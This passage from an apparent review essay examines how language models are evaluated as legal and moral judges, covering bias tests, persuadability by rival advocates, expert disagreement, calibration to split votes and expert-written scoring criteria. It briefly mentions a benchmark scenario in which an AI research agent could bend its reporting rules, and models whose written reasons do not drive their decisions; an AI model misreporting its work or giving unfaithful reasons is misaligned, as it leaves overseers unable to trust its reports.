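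The experts also used judgement in listing irrelevant characteristics. They left out some combinations where the characteristic could be legally relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Someone else might have left out different combinations, as the example of the doctor and the receptionist suggests.

All 16 models are now old, so these estimates of bias may be out of date. However, Hu and colleagues found that neither a model's release date nor its size significantly affected its fairness. Sixteen models are too few to rule out an improvement, but the result is a reason not to assume that newer models are fairer without testing them.

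### Can a better advocate change the result?

Judges hear arguments from both sides before they decide, but most of these experiments leave this step out. A judge should be open to a good argument, since a hearing is pointless if nothing the parties say can affect the decision. But she shouldn't simply side with whoever has the better lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) investigated where models fall between these extremes.

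They needed cases without an obvious answer, so they chose 15 appeals in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The experiment then worked as follows:

1. A model wrote a summary of each case, covering the facts and the main arguments.
2. Several "advocate" models, some more convincing than others, wrote arguments for each side.
3. A "judge" model read the facts and a selection of the arguments, and decided who should win.
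4. The researchers changed which advocate argued for which side and looked at how much the decisions changed.

In a hypothetical example, a judge model sides with a tenant 80 per cent of the time when she has the stronger advocate and 50 per cent when her landlord does. The law and the facts are the same, so the difference of 30 percentage points comes from the advocates. If both figures were 65 per cent, the quality of the advocate would make no difference. Neither result would be ideal. Equal figures might mean that the model's decision was fixed before it read the arguments.

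Suttle and Lillis report that models respond quite differently when two advocates oppose each other than when only one tries to persuade them. Much of the earlier research used a single persuader, so its results may not apply to courts. One such result, which they cite, is that larger models and those that reason before answering are harder to persuade. By contrast, Molfetta and colleagues found in a study of altered legal documents that larger models were more likely to accept false information that looked authoritative. These findings could both be true, since a model might resist a bad argument but still believe a forged date.

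The researchers also tried to separate the legal content of an argument from its rhetorical form, and compared the models' reactions with human experts' ratings of the arguments. Whether content or form persuades a model matters more than how much it is persuaded overall. If a model changes its decision because an advocate points out that the tenant had nowhere else to go, the change may reflect a morally relevant fact that the model had missed. But if better phrasing of the same point is enough to change the decision, the richer party has an advantage unrelated to the merits of the case.

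Disagreement among appeal judges is only a rough sign that a case is morally difficult, because judges also disagree about technical points. A model wrote the English and Irish summaries from the judges' opinions, so they leave out any facts the judges didn't mention. In a real trial, an advocate can argue that some other fact matters, which may be their most important task when the question is whether somebody acted reasonably or cruelly.

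## How can a model be evaluated when experts disagree?

Most of the studies so far scored a model by comparing its answers with a single expected answer. This works well enough when a clear rule, such as a speed limit, decides the case. But when the question is whether someone acted reasonably or dishonestly, the experts who supply the expected answers may disagree, and the model's score then depends on how researchers handle the disagreement.

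### How much do legally trained people disagree?

The percentage of answers on which people agree can be misleading, because people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Researchers usually correct for this. For two annotators (people who label examples), a standard measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the share of examples on which they agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same mix of labels at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea but can handle more than two annotators. By a common rule of thumb, labels are reliable if alpha is at least 0.80, and good enough for tentative conclusions if it is at least 0.67.

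Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, had four advanced law students label paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions. A paragraph was "formal" if it applied a rule mechanically and excluded social and economic considerations, "grand" if it treated the law as something judges keep improving in light of those considerations, and "none" otherwise. The students spent a semester discussing their disagreements and refining the instructions. Their agreement rose after they started using a chart that broke the decision into steps, but alpha, the measure of agreement, reached only 0.63.

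An alpha of 0.63 means that the students agreed on roughly 82 per cent of paragraphs, not 63 per cent, because alpha corrects for chance agreement. The final labels were about 68 per cent "none", 20 per cent "grand" and 12 per cent "formal", so two people labelling at random in these proportions would agree about 52 per cent of the time (0.68² + 0.20² + 0.12²). The students reached this level of agreement when they only had to recognise a style of reasoning, not judge whether it was any good.

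Agreement was much lower when experts had to pick out the facts that mattered. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two experts in human rights law to read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article the applicant claimed had been violated, the experts predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. The average kappa for their highlighting was 0.24, and the highest for any claim was 0.56.

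A kappa of 0.24 is low. Suppose one expert highlights 175 words of a 1,000-word account and another highlights 135, which are about the average shares in the study. If they highlighted at random, they would have about 24 words in common. With a kappa of 0.24, they have about 55.

Some of this disagreement came from the task, not from different moral views. The experts agreed less when they knew that the applicant had claimed Article 6 but not which part of it, and when the account of the facts had more paragraphs. Similarly, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2024), in *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question*, report that practising lawyers often disagree about a problem described by a member of the public, especially if the description is legally imprecise.

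Xu and colleagues report, with surprise, that the two experts agreed more about the relevant facts when they predicted different outcomes. This conflicts with their definition of the variable comparing the experts' predictions, in which a value of 1 means the predictions were the same. If that definition is right, the experts agreed more about the facts when they agreed about the outcome, as one would expect. The reported finding, if correct, would be good evidence that people can notice the same facts and weigh them differently.

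Law students agreed better on more clerical tasks in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024). Two students had a kappa of 0.91 for finding references to other laws, but only 0.62 for finding the terms that a provision defines. Three others had an alpha of 0.61 for finding exceptions, which rose to 0.79 after they reviewed the passages they had labelled differently, without seeing each other's labels. A second look can therefore remove some disagreement, but alpha for "if–then" statements fell from 0.78 to 0.74 after one.

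### When judges divide

Judges' votes are another source of evidence. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024) collected the votes on 17,604 claims at the European Court of Human Rights, where most contested cases go to seven judges and a few go to seventeen. About 7 per cent of the votes were split. In about 60 per cent of the split votes among seven judges, only one judge dissented.

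The judges' level of agreement isn't comparable with the two experts', although it looks much higher. Judges discuss a case before they vote, while the experts worked alone. The judges were also voting on the outcome, which people can agree on for different reasons.

Votes were slightly more divided when the state accused of the violation ranked high for democracy. Xu and colleagues report that votes were also more divided when the applicant was vulnerable, a category that the Convention doesn't define. The evidence for this second finding is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests, because the test statistic of −1.89 would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.06, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

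They had also expected more disagreement in the Court's "key cases", which often raise new legal issues, but found less. The Court chooses these cases after deciding them, and legal experts suggested that it may prefer to promote decisions its judges agreed on. A dataset made from leading cases could therefore understate how much judges disagree.

### One label or many?

Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, reviewed how researchers label legal data for machine learning and found that every dataset he analysed had removed all traces of disagreement. The papers that introduced the datasets often gave little detail about how researchers turned several people's labels into a final one. According to *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, Braun examined 29 publications. Where they reported agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, the average was 0.677, barely enough for tentative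 conclusions, and the highest was 0.78.

The usual way to remove disagreement is to keep the majority's answer. A 7–0 vote and a 4–3 vote then both get the same label, although replacing one judge could have reversed the second. Majority labels also depend on who is on the panel. If 60 per cent of all experts think a driver took reasonable care, a randomly chosen panel of five will have a majority for the opposite view about 32 per cent of the time.

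Researchers can also drop the examples people disagree on. *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, a study of how people label the feelings expressed in text, warns that this makes systems look more accurate than they are. For a legal model, dropping these examples would also remove most of the cases where moral judgement is difficult.

The alternative is to keep all the labels. Suppose again that 60 per cent of experts think the driver took reasonable care and 40 per cent think he didn't. One model gives "reasonable" a probability of 0.60, and another gives it 0.99. Both models' most probable answer is "reasonable", so they are equally accurate. To tell them apart, we can use the expected log loss, which is the average penalty over all the experts' labels:

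L = −[0.6 log *p* + 0.4 log(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to "reasonable". The results depend heavily on which labels the researchers kept:

| Measure | Model that gives 0.60 | Model that gives 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable answer matches the majority | Yes | Yes |
| Log loss against the majority label only | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Expected log loss against all the labels | 0.67 | 1.85 |

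The overconfident model scores better against the majority label alone but much worse against all the labels, because it gives a probability of 0.01 to a view that 40 per cent of experts hold. The loss of 0.67 is also the lowest possible for a 60/40 split. A model can therefore have a higher loss on hard cases than on easy ones without making a mistake, so researchers should compare its loss with the lowest possible loss for each case.

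### Can models learn the split?

Xu and colleagues tried to teach this to a model by replacing the usual labels with vote shares. If six judges out of seven had found a violation, the model's target was 6/7 instead of 1. They compared this with ordinary training and with temperature scaling, a correction after training that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Here it pulled them towards 0.5. The gap in the table is the average difference between the model's probability and the judges' vote share, in percentage points:

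| Method | F1 on split votes | Gap on split votes | Gap on unanimous votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary labels | 53.7 | 41.0 | 25.1 |
| Vote shares | 46.2 | 40.7 | 24.7 |
| Ordinary labels, then temperature scaling | 53.7 | 28.3 | 37.2 |

Training on vote shares hardly reduced the gap and made the predictions less accurate. One likely reason is that few votes were split, so the new targets were nearly always the same as the old ones. The results are also uncertain because the test set had only 112 split votes.

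Temperature scaling appears to work well on split votes, but it does so by making the model less confident about every case, including those on which all the judges agreed. It also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from about 24 points to 3. The usual test of calibration checks, for example, whether a model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8. A model can therefore pass this test without being able to identify which cases divide judges.

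*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tested language models on questions about the legal philosophy of court opinions and dissents, with "hard to say" as a possible answer. Three people also answered each question, and the less they agreed, the less certain the models were. When a model and a person differed, it was mostly, it seemed, because the model answered "hard to say" and the person picked a side, not because they had opposite readings. This is encouraging, although a model that answers "hard to say" hasn't estimated how many people take each side. A model can also find a question hard because the text is confusing, even if careful readers all agree.

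### When should a model match the split?

A model should match the split in opinion when its purpose is to describe what people think. A judge might want to know whether other judges would find a case difficult, or how divided the public is about whether some conduct was dishonest. In either case, a model that gives 0.99 when people divide 60/40 is wrong.

Matching the split among experts is also a reasonable aim when the experts had the relevant information, considered each other's arguments and still disagreed for reasons the law allows them to count. Philosophers dispute whether such cases have a single right answer, but a probability of 0.99 would express more certainty than the best available evidence supports. A probability that matched the split would be a useful warning that the case needs fuller argument. It should not be used to decide the case, because a model that answered at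 random in a 60/40 ratio would treat drivers in identical cases differently.

But experts' labels can also differ because some experts were careless or prejudiced. Suppose 80 per cent of experts say that a driver took reasonable care, but only 60 per cent say so about the same driving when his name suggests that he is an immigrant. A model scored against all these labels would have the lowest expected log loss if it gave reasonable care a probability of 0.80 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. The model with the best score would therefore reproduce the experts' prejudice.

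Researchers can't see the problem from either set of labels alone, since 60/40 is an ordinary split. They have to give experts both versions of the case and compare the answers, as Hu and colleagues did with models and Chinese sentences. They could also ask the experts for reasons. Some of the 40 per cent might say that the road was wet and the driver should have slowed down, which is a reason to keep their labels. If they give no reason, or only reasons that apply equally to the other driver, there is a good case for giving their labels less weight.

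Keeping all the labels doesn't avoid moral judgement, because someone still has to decide which reasons for a label are acceptable. But it makes that judgement easier to check, since other people can see which labels the researchers discounted and object. They can't do this if only the majority label is kept.

### Whose approval counts?

Experts are only one of the audiences that Valvoda and colleagues think a judgment has to persuade. A small example shows how much can depend on the weight each audience gets. The figures are invented, and each is the share of a group that approves of a model's decisions:

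| Group | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Litigants | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Legislators | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Legal scholars | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| General public | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If all four groups count equally, B is better, with an average of 0.60 against 0.55 for A. Now suppose that litigants get a weight of 0.2, legislators and scholars 0.1 each, and the public 0.6. A is then better, with 0.65 against 0.54. In general, A comes out ahead whenever

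0.3*l* + 0.2*p* > 0.2*g* + 0.5*s*,

where *l*, *p*, *g* and *s* are the weights of litigants, the public, legislators and scholars. More data about approval would not tell us which weights to use. Someone could defend the public's large weight on democratic grounds, or the scholars' on the grounds that they are more likely to notice a bad precedent.

The weights would not matter if all four groups preferred the same model. Researchers should therefore publish each group's figures separately, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on weights they would reject.

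Approval is an imperfect measure even within one group. Litigants have a reason to approve of decisions in their favour, and members of the public may have read only a headline about the case. A company that decided how much weight to give each group's approval after seeing the results could make either model look better.

### Is a persuasive decision a good one?

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposed a test that seems to avoid these problems. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he argues that we should in principle accept a program as a judge if it can regularly win opinion-writing competitions against human judges and is adequately secure against hacking, even though its opinions don't come from human judgement. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) describes the test as a legal version of the Turing test, in which a panel of people decides whether the program's opinions are at least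 as good as a human judge's.

Lawyers argue their side of a case in documents called briefs. Volokh thinks that if a program regularly won competitions for writing briefs, the same technology could write judicial opinions. Persuasiveness is a natural measure of a brief, because a brief is supposed to persuade. The controversial step in his argument is applying the same measure to judges, which Valvoda and colleagues reject.

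A persuasive opinion may not be right, an objection Volokh anticipated. One reason he chose persuasiveness as the test seems to be that law is too indeterminate for anybody to show that a machine's decisions are more accurate than a person's. If we can't measure correctness directly, we can't use it to show that human judges are better either. Axios quotes him as finding it hard to see why we should prefer judges who are "proven to produce a worse work product".

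This is a fair challenge to anyone who demands proof of correctness from machines but not from people. But how well persuasiveness indicates correctness may depend on whether the writer is a person or a model. A human judge usually has to understand a dispute to write a convincing opinion about it. Developers can train a model directly on what readers find convincing, and it may then win more competitions without deciding cases any better.

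The panel's evidence is also limited if its members read only the opinions, because a model could persuade them by leaving out a fact that would have changed their minds. The members would need the full case file and both sides' arguments to notice such omissions. They might also share a prejudice, and an opinion that appealed to that prejudice would then do well.

Evaluators could check whether the test measures more than good writing by having the model write two opinions that reach opposite results in the same case, such as one holding that Phil Ivey cheated at Punto Banco and one holding that he did not. If the panel preferred both to the human judges' opinions, its preference could not be good evidence that a result was right, because the two results contradict each other. The preference would be stronger evidence if only one of the opinions persuaded the panel.

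Volokh's test also needs a panel, which again raises the problem of how to weight different groups' judgements. In the invented example, scholars would prefer model B and litigants would prefer model A, so the winner would depend on who was on the panel.

Others have tried to measure the results of decisions instead. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* describes a claim, based on outcomes after the decision, that machines are more accurate than judges in bail cases, but argues that such comparisons are very difficult to make. For example, researchers can count how many released people fail to return for trial, but they can't observe whether those kept in jail would have returned. Even with complete data, people would still have to decide how to weigh liberty against missed hearings.

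### Scoring the reasons

People who disagree about a decision may still agree that one of the reasons for it was bad, or that an important consideration was missing. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a law that allows 15 days to file an appeal. A lawyer files on day 16 because he was in hospital. A formalist judge would dismiss the appeal because the law contains no exception, while another judge might accept it because dismissal would be unfair. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about the result, but many would think a judgment should at least mention the hospital.

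Reading thousands of judgments to find moral reasoning takes a long time, so researchers have tried to automate some of it. In an early attempt, *Automated Classification of Modes of Moral Reasoning in Judicial Decisions*, Mainali, Meier and colleagues looked for consequentialist reasoning, which judges an act by its results, and deontological reasoning, which judges it by whether it conforms to a duty or moral rule. They trained a simple classifier on pieces of 25 philosophy papers, and it classified over 90 per cent of the test pieces correctly. They then applied it to US appeals court opinions from 1883 to 2013 and found a jump in consequentialist reasoning in the 1930s.

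The classifier seems to have learned vocabulary more than moral reasoning. It rated a paragraph about "antidumping duties", which are taxes on imports, as strongly deontological. The paragraphs it rated as strongly consequentialist included one on a dispute over the word "code" in a patent and another on reading the rules of bankruptcy together. The bankruptcy passage has nothing to do with consequences, though Mainali and colleagues call it "clearly emblematic" of consequentialist reasoning. They accept that the trend may partly reflect more frequent use of words like "code" and "rule". The high test score is also weaker evidence than it appears, because pieces of the same paper could appear in both the training and the test data.

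Labels from legal experts work better. Koref and colleagues had experts label the types of argument in 9,183 paragraphs from 272 decisions of the two highest Czech courts for ordinary cases. The eight types included arguments from the wording of the law, its purpose, legal principles and values, and practical consequences. The best model scored 77.5 out of 100 on a version of F1 for identifying the types, and 83.8 for classifying whole decisions as formalist or not.

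The experts labelled whole decisions because counting the arguments in each one can mislead. A judge might cite the wording of a law ten times and then decide the case on one principle of fairness. Other experts would also define some of the categories differently. For example, Koref and colleagues treat arguments from a law's history as non-formalist, although they accept that German lawyers might see them as formalist.

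Thalken and colleagues used their students' labels to train several models. The best scored 0.70 on macro-F1, while GPT-4, a general model from 2023, scored only 0.22 when given the definitions the students had used and 0.45 when given examples instead. Current models may do much better. The trained model's results broadly fit historians' account of the Supreme Court, in which formal reasoning declined after 1905 and returned in the 1980s. This is some evidence that labels can be useful even when the people who made them often disagreed.

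The same disagreement limits how well any model can score. In the 2023 study of human rights cases, Xu and colleagues compared the words that most influenced a model's prediction with the words that the experts had highlighted. Agreement (kappa) was about 0.12 with one expert and 0.10 with the other. These scores are low, but the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.24, so it would be unfair to expect a model to score close to 1. More worryingly, giving the models the text of the relevant article improved their predictions but hardly changed their agreement with the experts. The models may have predicted more outcomes correctly without relying any more on the facts that the experts thought mattered.

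Researchers could use such tools to compare a model's opinions with judges' opinions on the same cases. If the model rarely discussed practical consequences and the judges often did, the difference would be worth investigating. GPT-5.4 left out a practical point of this kind in the case about a prisoner's mail. A classifier can detect whether an opinion mentions a consideration, but experts would have to read the opinions and score how sensibly the model weighed it, ideally against criteria written beforehand.

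A model may also give good written reasons that had little to do with its decision. For example, it might accept the late appeal and write a thoughtful paragraph about the lawyer's stay in hospital. Researchers could test whether the stay affected the decision by removing it from the facts and running the case again. If the model still accepted the appeal, the stay probably didn't decide the outcome.

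## How can domain experts help to shape a model?

Discovering that a model failed to account for something important, such as a lawyer's stay in hospital, does not correct the next version. Valvoda and colleagues want experts to be involved earlier, by helping to develop the model's moral sense, and they present this as in line with Talat and colleagues.

### What the two papers recommend

Talat and colleagues instead recommended that multi-disciplinary teams research machine ethics, because computer scientists working alone often make simplistic assumptions about other fields. Their main example was the original Delphi paper, which described applying ethical theories to complex real-life situations as "arbitrary and simplistic".

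But they consider any model of this kind "unsafe at any accuracy", even one built by a better team, and they think automating ethical decisions is incompatible with ethics as a social activity. They compare AI safety to seat belts, which prevent injuries without any understanding of morality. On this view, developers should work directly on harms such as demographic bias, and models should help people make decisions instead of making moral judgements themselves.

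Valvoda and colleagues therefore go further than the paper they cite. They want experts to help give a model a moral sense, which assumes that it should have one. This is surprising, because Valvoda and Cotterell worked on both papers. It is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the later paper that lists moral decision-making among the tasks that should not be automated.

The two passages are compatible if the moral sense belongs to a tool that makes no decisions. Valvoda and colleagues point out that lawyers have to discuss ethics in court because judges take it into account. A drafting tool for lawyers would be better if it could recognise a harsh contract term, even though a human judge would decide whether to enforce it. However, they don't say this explicitly.

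The recommendation does not specify which experts to include, when they should contribute or how much power they should have. In a dispute over a loan, a contract lawyer, a debt adviser and a moral philosopher would probably notice different things. Any of them could help to choose the training data, write the labels, test the finished model or monitor it after release. The developer could treat their advice as binding or ignore it. The philosopher Regina Rini co-wrote the revised Delphi paper, but Delphi still performs the task that Talat and colleagues object to, so adding an expert to a team may not change what the team builds.

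### A harsh penalty clause

An invented case helps show what experts could contribute. Dana borrows $1,000 to repair the car she drives to work. A clause on page 9 of the loan agreement sets a $600 penalty for any payment more than three days late. The clerk tells her to sign quickly because the shop is closing. Her employer then pays her wages late, she makes her second payment four days late, and the lender demands the $600, although the delay cost it about $15.

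Dana asks a court not to enforce the clause because it is unconscionable. American courts usually look for both a lack of real choice for the weaker party and terms that unreasonably favour the other side. The lender replies that the clause was in bold and that such penalties allow it to lend to people banks turn away.

### Marking misleading cues

A person who knows a court well can often quickly recognise when a model is relying on misleading cues. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) used this ability in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* to correct models that predict whether a state violated human rights.

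They found several misleading cues in a well-known dataset of about 11,000 cases. The Court rejects some complaints as inadmissible, for example because the applicant missed a deadline, without considering whether the state did anything wrong. The dataset labels these "no violation", and they make up 2,608 of the 3,549 training cases with that label. Almost all of them begin with a stock sentence about the applicant and their lawyer, so the word "represented" appears in 68 per cent of the cases labelled "no violation" and only 17 per cent of the others. The paragraph numbers also differ, and when the researchers removed them from the test cases, an ordinary model's macro-F1 fell from 81 to 51.

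Their correction worked as follows:

1. They trained small, simple models to predict outcomes from single words, removed the words these models had used, and repeated the process.
2. Oana Ichim, an expert on the Court and one of the paper's authors, sorted the removed words into legally relevant and misleading ones.
3. They retrained the main model in a way that discouraged it from keeping information about the misleading words, the length of the text or the identity of the state.

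In the last step, the main model turns the facts into a list of numbers, and an extra network tries to guess each misleading cue *k* from those numbers. The extra network learns to make its own loss, *L*ₖ, as small as possible. The main model learns to make

*L* − Σₖ λₖ*L*ₖ

as small as possible, where *L* is its loss on the outcome and λₖ is the importance of hiding cue *k*. Suppose *L* is 0.5, the only cue is the state's identity, and λ is 0.1. If the extra network can easily guess the state, with a loss of 0.2, the total is 0.48. If it can't, and its loss is 2.0, the total is 0.30. Training therefore favours numbers that don't reveal which state the case was about.

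To see whether this helped, the researchers compared the paragraphs that most influenced the model with those that an expert had marked as relevant. If the expert had marked five paragraphs, they took the model's top five and counted how many were the same. These are the average percentages:

| Method | Was there any violation? | Which articles did the state violate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random paragraphs | 28.22 | 36.65 |
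| Ordinary training | 29.73 | 40.10 |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 31.53 | 41.93 |
| All the corrections | 34.48 | 45.95 |

The corrections had little effect on how well the model predicted outcomes. Even after the corrections, more than half of the model's top paragraphs were ones that the expert had not marked. The samples were also small, with 25 cases for the first column and 50 for the second. In the first column, Ichim supplied both the list of misleading words and the marked paragraphs, so some of the improvement may reflect her own way of reading cases. The marked paragraphs in the second column came from an earlier study, which makes that result more convincing.

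Ichim's choices were also debatable. She considered a word relevant only if it could enter legal reasoning on its own. She rejected "religious" because the legally important word is "freedom", and she also rejected "arrested" and "detained" for predicting which articles a state had violated. Detention is often what an applicant complains about, so hiding the word "detained" from a model seems risky. Another expert might well have kept it, since two legally trained people in Watson and colleagues' study agreed on only 73 per cent of a similar list.

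In Dana's case, an expert might see that the lender's name, the word "penalty" and the phrase "single mother" helped to predict past rulings. The expert should keep "penalty" but remove the name, because the lender's past wins don't make its clause fairer. "Single mother" is harder to decide on, since being a single mother doesn't make the clause harsher but might help to show that Dana had little choice. The expert could also mark the passages about the hurried signing and the lender's $15 loss.

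These corrections don't change the labels. If courts in the training data regularly enforced cruel penalty clauses, the corrected model would still learn to enforce them, and would base its decisions on more acceptable passages.

### Writing down factors and values

Experts can instead write down the considerations that ought to matter and leave the model to find them in a case. Researchers in AI and law have long described cases by their factors, which are typical patterns of fact that favour one side. In 2003, Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor proposed linking each factor to a value that a decision for that side would promote. A past decision then shows which values the court preferred when they conflicted. An expert might describe Dana's case like this:

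| Factor | Favours | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clerk hurried her | Dana | Free choice |
| The penalty is far above the lender's loss | Dana | Fair exchange |
| The clause was in bold | Lender | Certainty about contracts |
| Penalties make it possible to lend to riskier borrowers | Lender | Access to credit |

Suppose a court once refused to enforce a huge penalty even though the clause was in bold and nobody had hurried the borrower. That decision implies that fair exchange mattered more than certainty, at least for a penalty of that size. We can't infer from it whether fair exchange matters more than access to credit, because nobody raised that point. The expert could rank the two herself or record that the question is open. Either way, other people can see which question requires a moral choice.

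Somebody still has to decide which factors are present in a new case. *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) used language models for part of this task. It used a chart of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention, drafted from official documents and expert knowledge. The chart has the outcome at the top, followed by five issues, such as whether the trial took place within a reasonable time, then 18 factors, and finally 34 more detailed factors. The state has respected Article 6 only if it satisfies all five issues. Some conditions lower in the chart need only one of several factors. For example, delays were not unreasonable if the applicant was responsible for them or if they were justified.

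The researchers recruited 27 final-year law students to label 695 cases. The students marked each issue and each of the 18 factors as satisfied, not satisfied or irrelevant. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.55 for violations and 0.57 for other cases. The 34 detailed factors would have been too many to keep in mind, so the researchers calculated their labels from the level above.

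They then trained a separate model for every issue and factor. The students had read the Court's reasoning, but the models read only the facts. These are the average F1 scores for recognising which issues and factors were relevant:

| Level of the chart | Models | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 issues | 54.97 | 32.77 |
| 18 factors | 36.56 | 16.19 |
| 34 detailed factors | 38.18 | 14.77 |

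The models clearly learned something, but they were poor at recognising rare factors, and some scored zero. They were small models of a type that dates from 2018. A current model can read a whole case file and a description of each factor, so it would probably do much better.

A more basic limitation is that Mumford and colleagues combined "satisfied" and "not satisfied" into a single label. The models learned whether a factor mattered to a case, but not whether it was satisfied. In Dana's case, such a model might identify the size of the penalty as relevant without estimating whether it was excessive. The study also covered only factors, not the values behind them.

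Experts can split a broad moral question into narrower ones, but some of these will still be moral questions. The chart's detailed factors include "Fair Balance in Presenting Case" and "Delays Justified", and two judges could disagree about either one. It is easy to say that $600 is far above a loss of $15, but harder to say whether $40 is. A chart made of "and" and "or" conditions also handles matters of degree poorly. It can require that nobody hurried the borrower, but it can't give a slight hurry less weight when the terms are generous.

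Sixteen of the students in the study had taken a course on the Convention and 11 had not. Those who had taken it agreed with the majority of the other students 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 95.1 per cent for those who had not. Mumford and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the course made students more reliable, but the difference is tiny and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). Specialised knowledge may matter much more for drafting a chart than for applying one.

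### Writing criteria for good reasoning

Experts can also list what a good judgment in Dana's case would have to discuss, whoever wins. *MoReBench* (2025) applied this idea to moral dilemmas in general. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In one scenario, someone must decide whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In another, an AI research agent could bend its reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

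For each scenario, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria and gave each one a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed them and could add or edit criteria. Going by the paper's description of the score, it is roughly

100 × (total weight of the satisfied criteria) / (total weight of all the criteria),

leaving out the minus signs. A response satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the mistake it describes. A legal expert might write these criteria for Dana's case:

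| Criterion | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Compares the $600 penalty with the lender's loss | +3 |
| Considers whether Dana had a real chance to read and refuse the clause | +2 |
| Considers how a ruling against such clauses would affect other borrowers | +2 |
| Considers why the payment was late | +1 |
| Treats Dana's signature as enough to settle the case | −3 |

A judgment that satisfied the first two criteria and avoided the mistake, but left out other borrowers and the reason for the delay, would score 8/11, or about 73%. A judgment for the lender could get the same score as one for Dana.

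*MoReBench* mainly scored the "thinking" that a model writes before its answer, though some companies release only a summary of it. Across 14 models from 2025, all now old, the thinking met 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9 per cent of those about explaining how different considerations bear on each other. These averages follow from the paper's scores for the individual models, but its text gives lower ones.

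To test whether the criteria favoured one side, the researchers had two groups of experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The groups' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, were not significantly different. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers assigned the first group's conclusions at random. If the criteria favoured the borrower in one case and the lender in another, each group would be on the favoured side about half the time, and the averages would match despite the bias. A better test would measure the gap between the two scores in each case.

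Two experts who checked whether responses satisfied the criteria had a kappa of 0.75, much higher than the 0.24 for human rights experts who highlighted relevant facts. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but it makes sense that people agree more about whether a judgment mentions the lender's loss than about whether the loss matters, which the expert who wrote the criterion had already decided.

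Criteria of this kind reward a model for mentioning things. A judgment could compare the $600 with the $15, discuss everything else on the list, and then rule for the lender because Dana has an expensive phone. It would score 100 unless the expert had anticipated that mistake. Long responses also have more chances to satisfy criteria. The smaller of two open models from OpenAI did better than the larger one on all five types of criteria, possibly because small models write out more of their reasoning. *MoReBench* therefore reports a second score that corrects for length, but the correction is severe, since a response twice as long loses half its score.

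Similarly, in law, Raina and colleagues had students rate how fully GPT-5.4 covered each step of the test for freedom of expression. Such scores shape a model only if developers train it to score higher, which other researchers have begun to do with written criteria.

### Deliberating over sample cases

Some experts find it easier to discuss a particular case than to list factors or criteria. Hospital staff discuss patients whose care raises difficult ethical questions, and law teachers use fictional cases similarly. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) argues that the detail in a case helps people reconcile their differences and work towards a shared understanding.

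Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed a way to use such discussions to guide a chatbot. Their example was legal advice, and the process has four steps:

1. Researchers collect realistic questions. They gathered 33, many of them from a Reddit forum where people ask for legal help.
2. Experts discuss which kinds of response would be appropriate and which facts this depends on. Twenty legal experts, including two law students, did so in six online workshops in August 2023.
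3. A language model writes new versions of each question by changing those facts.
4. Members of the public rate the possible responses to each version and correct any versions that don't make sense.

The experts chose among five types of response: a warning that the question breaks the rules, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer with legal facts, and a follow-up question. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether any players were children and which states the company operated in.

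Suppose Dana asks a chatbot whether she has to pay the $600. The experts might say the answer depends on which state she lives in, whether the lender has already sued her and what the clerk told her. They could draft a policy under which the chatbot asks about these facts, explains what "unconscionable" means, avoids predicting who will win, and tells her where to get free legal help. The language model could then write versions of her case with penalties of $25, $150 and $600, and the public would rate the responses to each.

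In this process, the experts identify the relevant facts, but the public decides which responses are appropriate. This makes it the most democratic method, but laypeople may not recognise bad legal advice. According to *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), people favoured a language model's advice over a lawyer's even though they could tell the two apart. A confident but mistaken answer to Dana might get high ratings.

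*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), whose author has since begun working with this team, explains that cases are useful mainly because people can agree about a particular case even when they would never agree on a general principle or what it means. A libertarian and a socialist might both refuse to enforce Dana's penalty, for example. But their agreement doesn't settle whether a later borrower who owes $150, and whom nobody hurried, should be treated the same way. A later judge had the same difficulty with the ginger beer ruling, and a model that uses these cases as precedents would have to resolve it somehow.

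Feng and colleagues propose a method and give preliminary examples. Their experts considered what a chatbot should tell a user, not how a court should decide. Judges could use the same method for court decisions by discussing Dana's case and recording which changes to it would alter the result.

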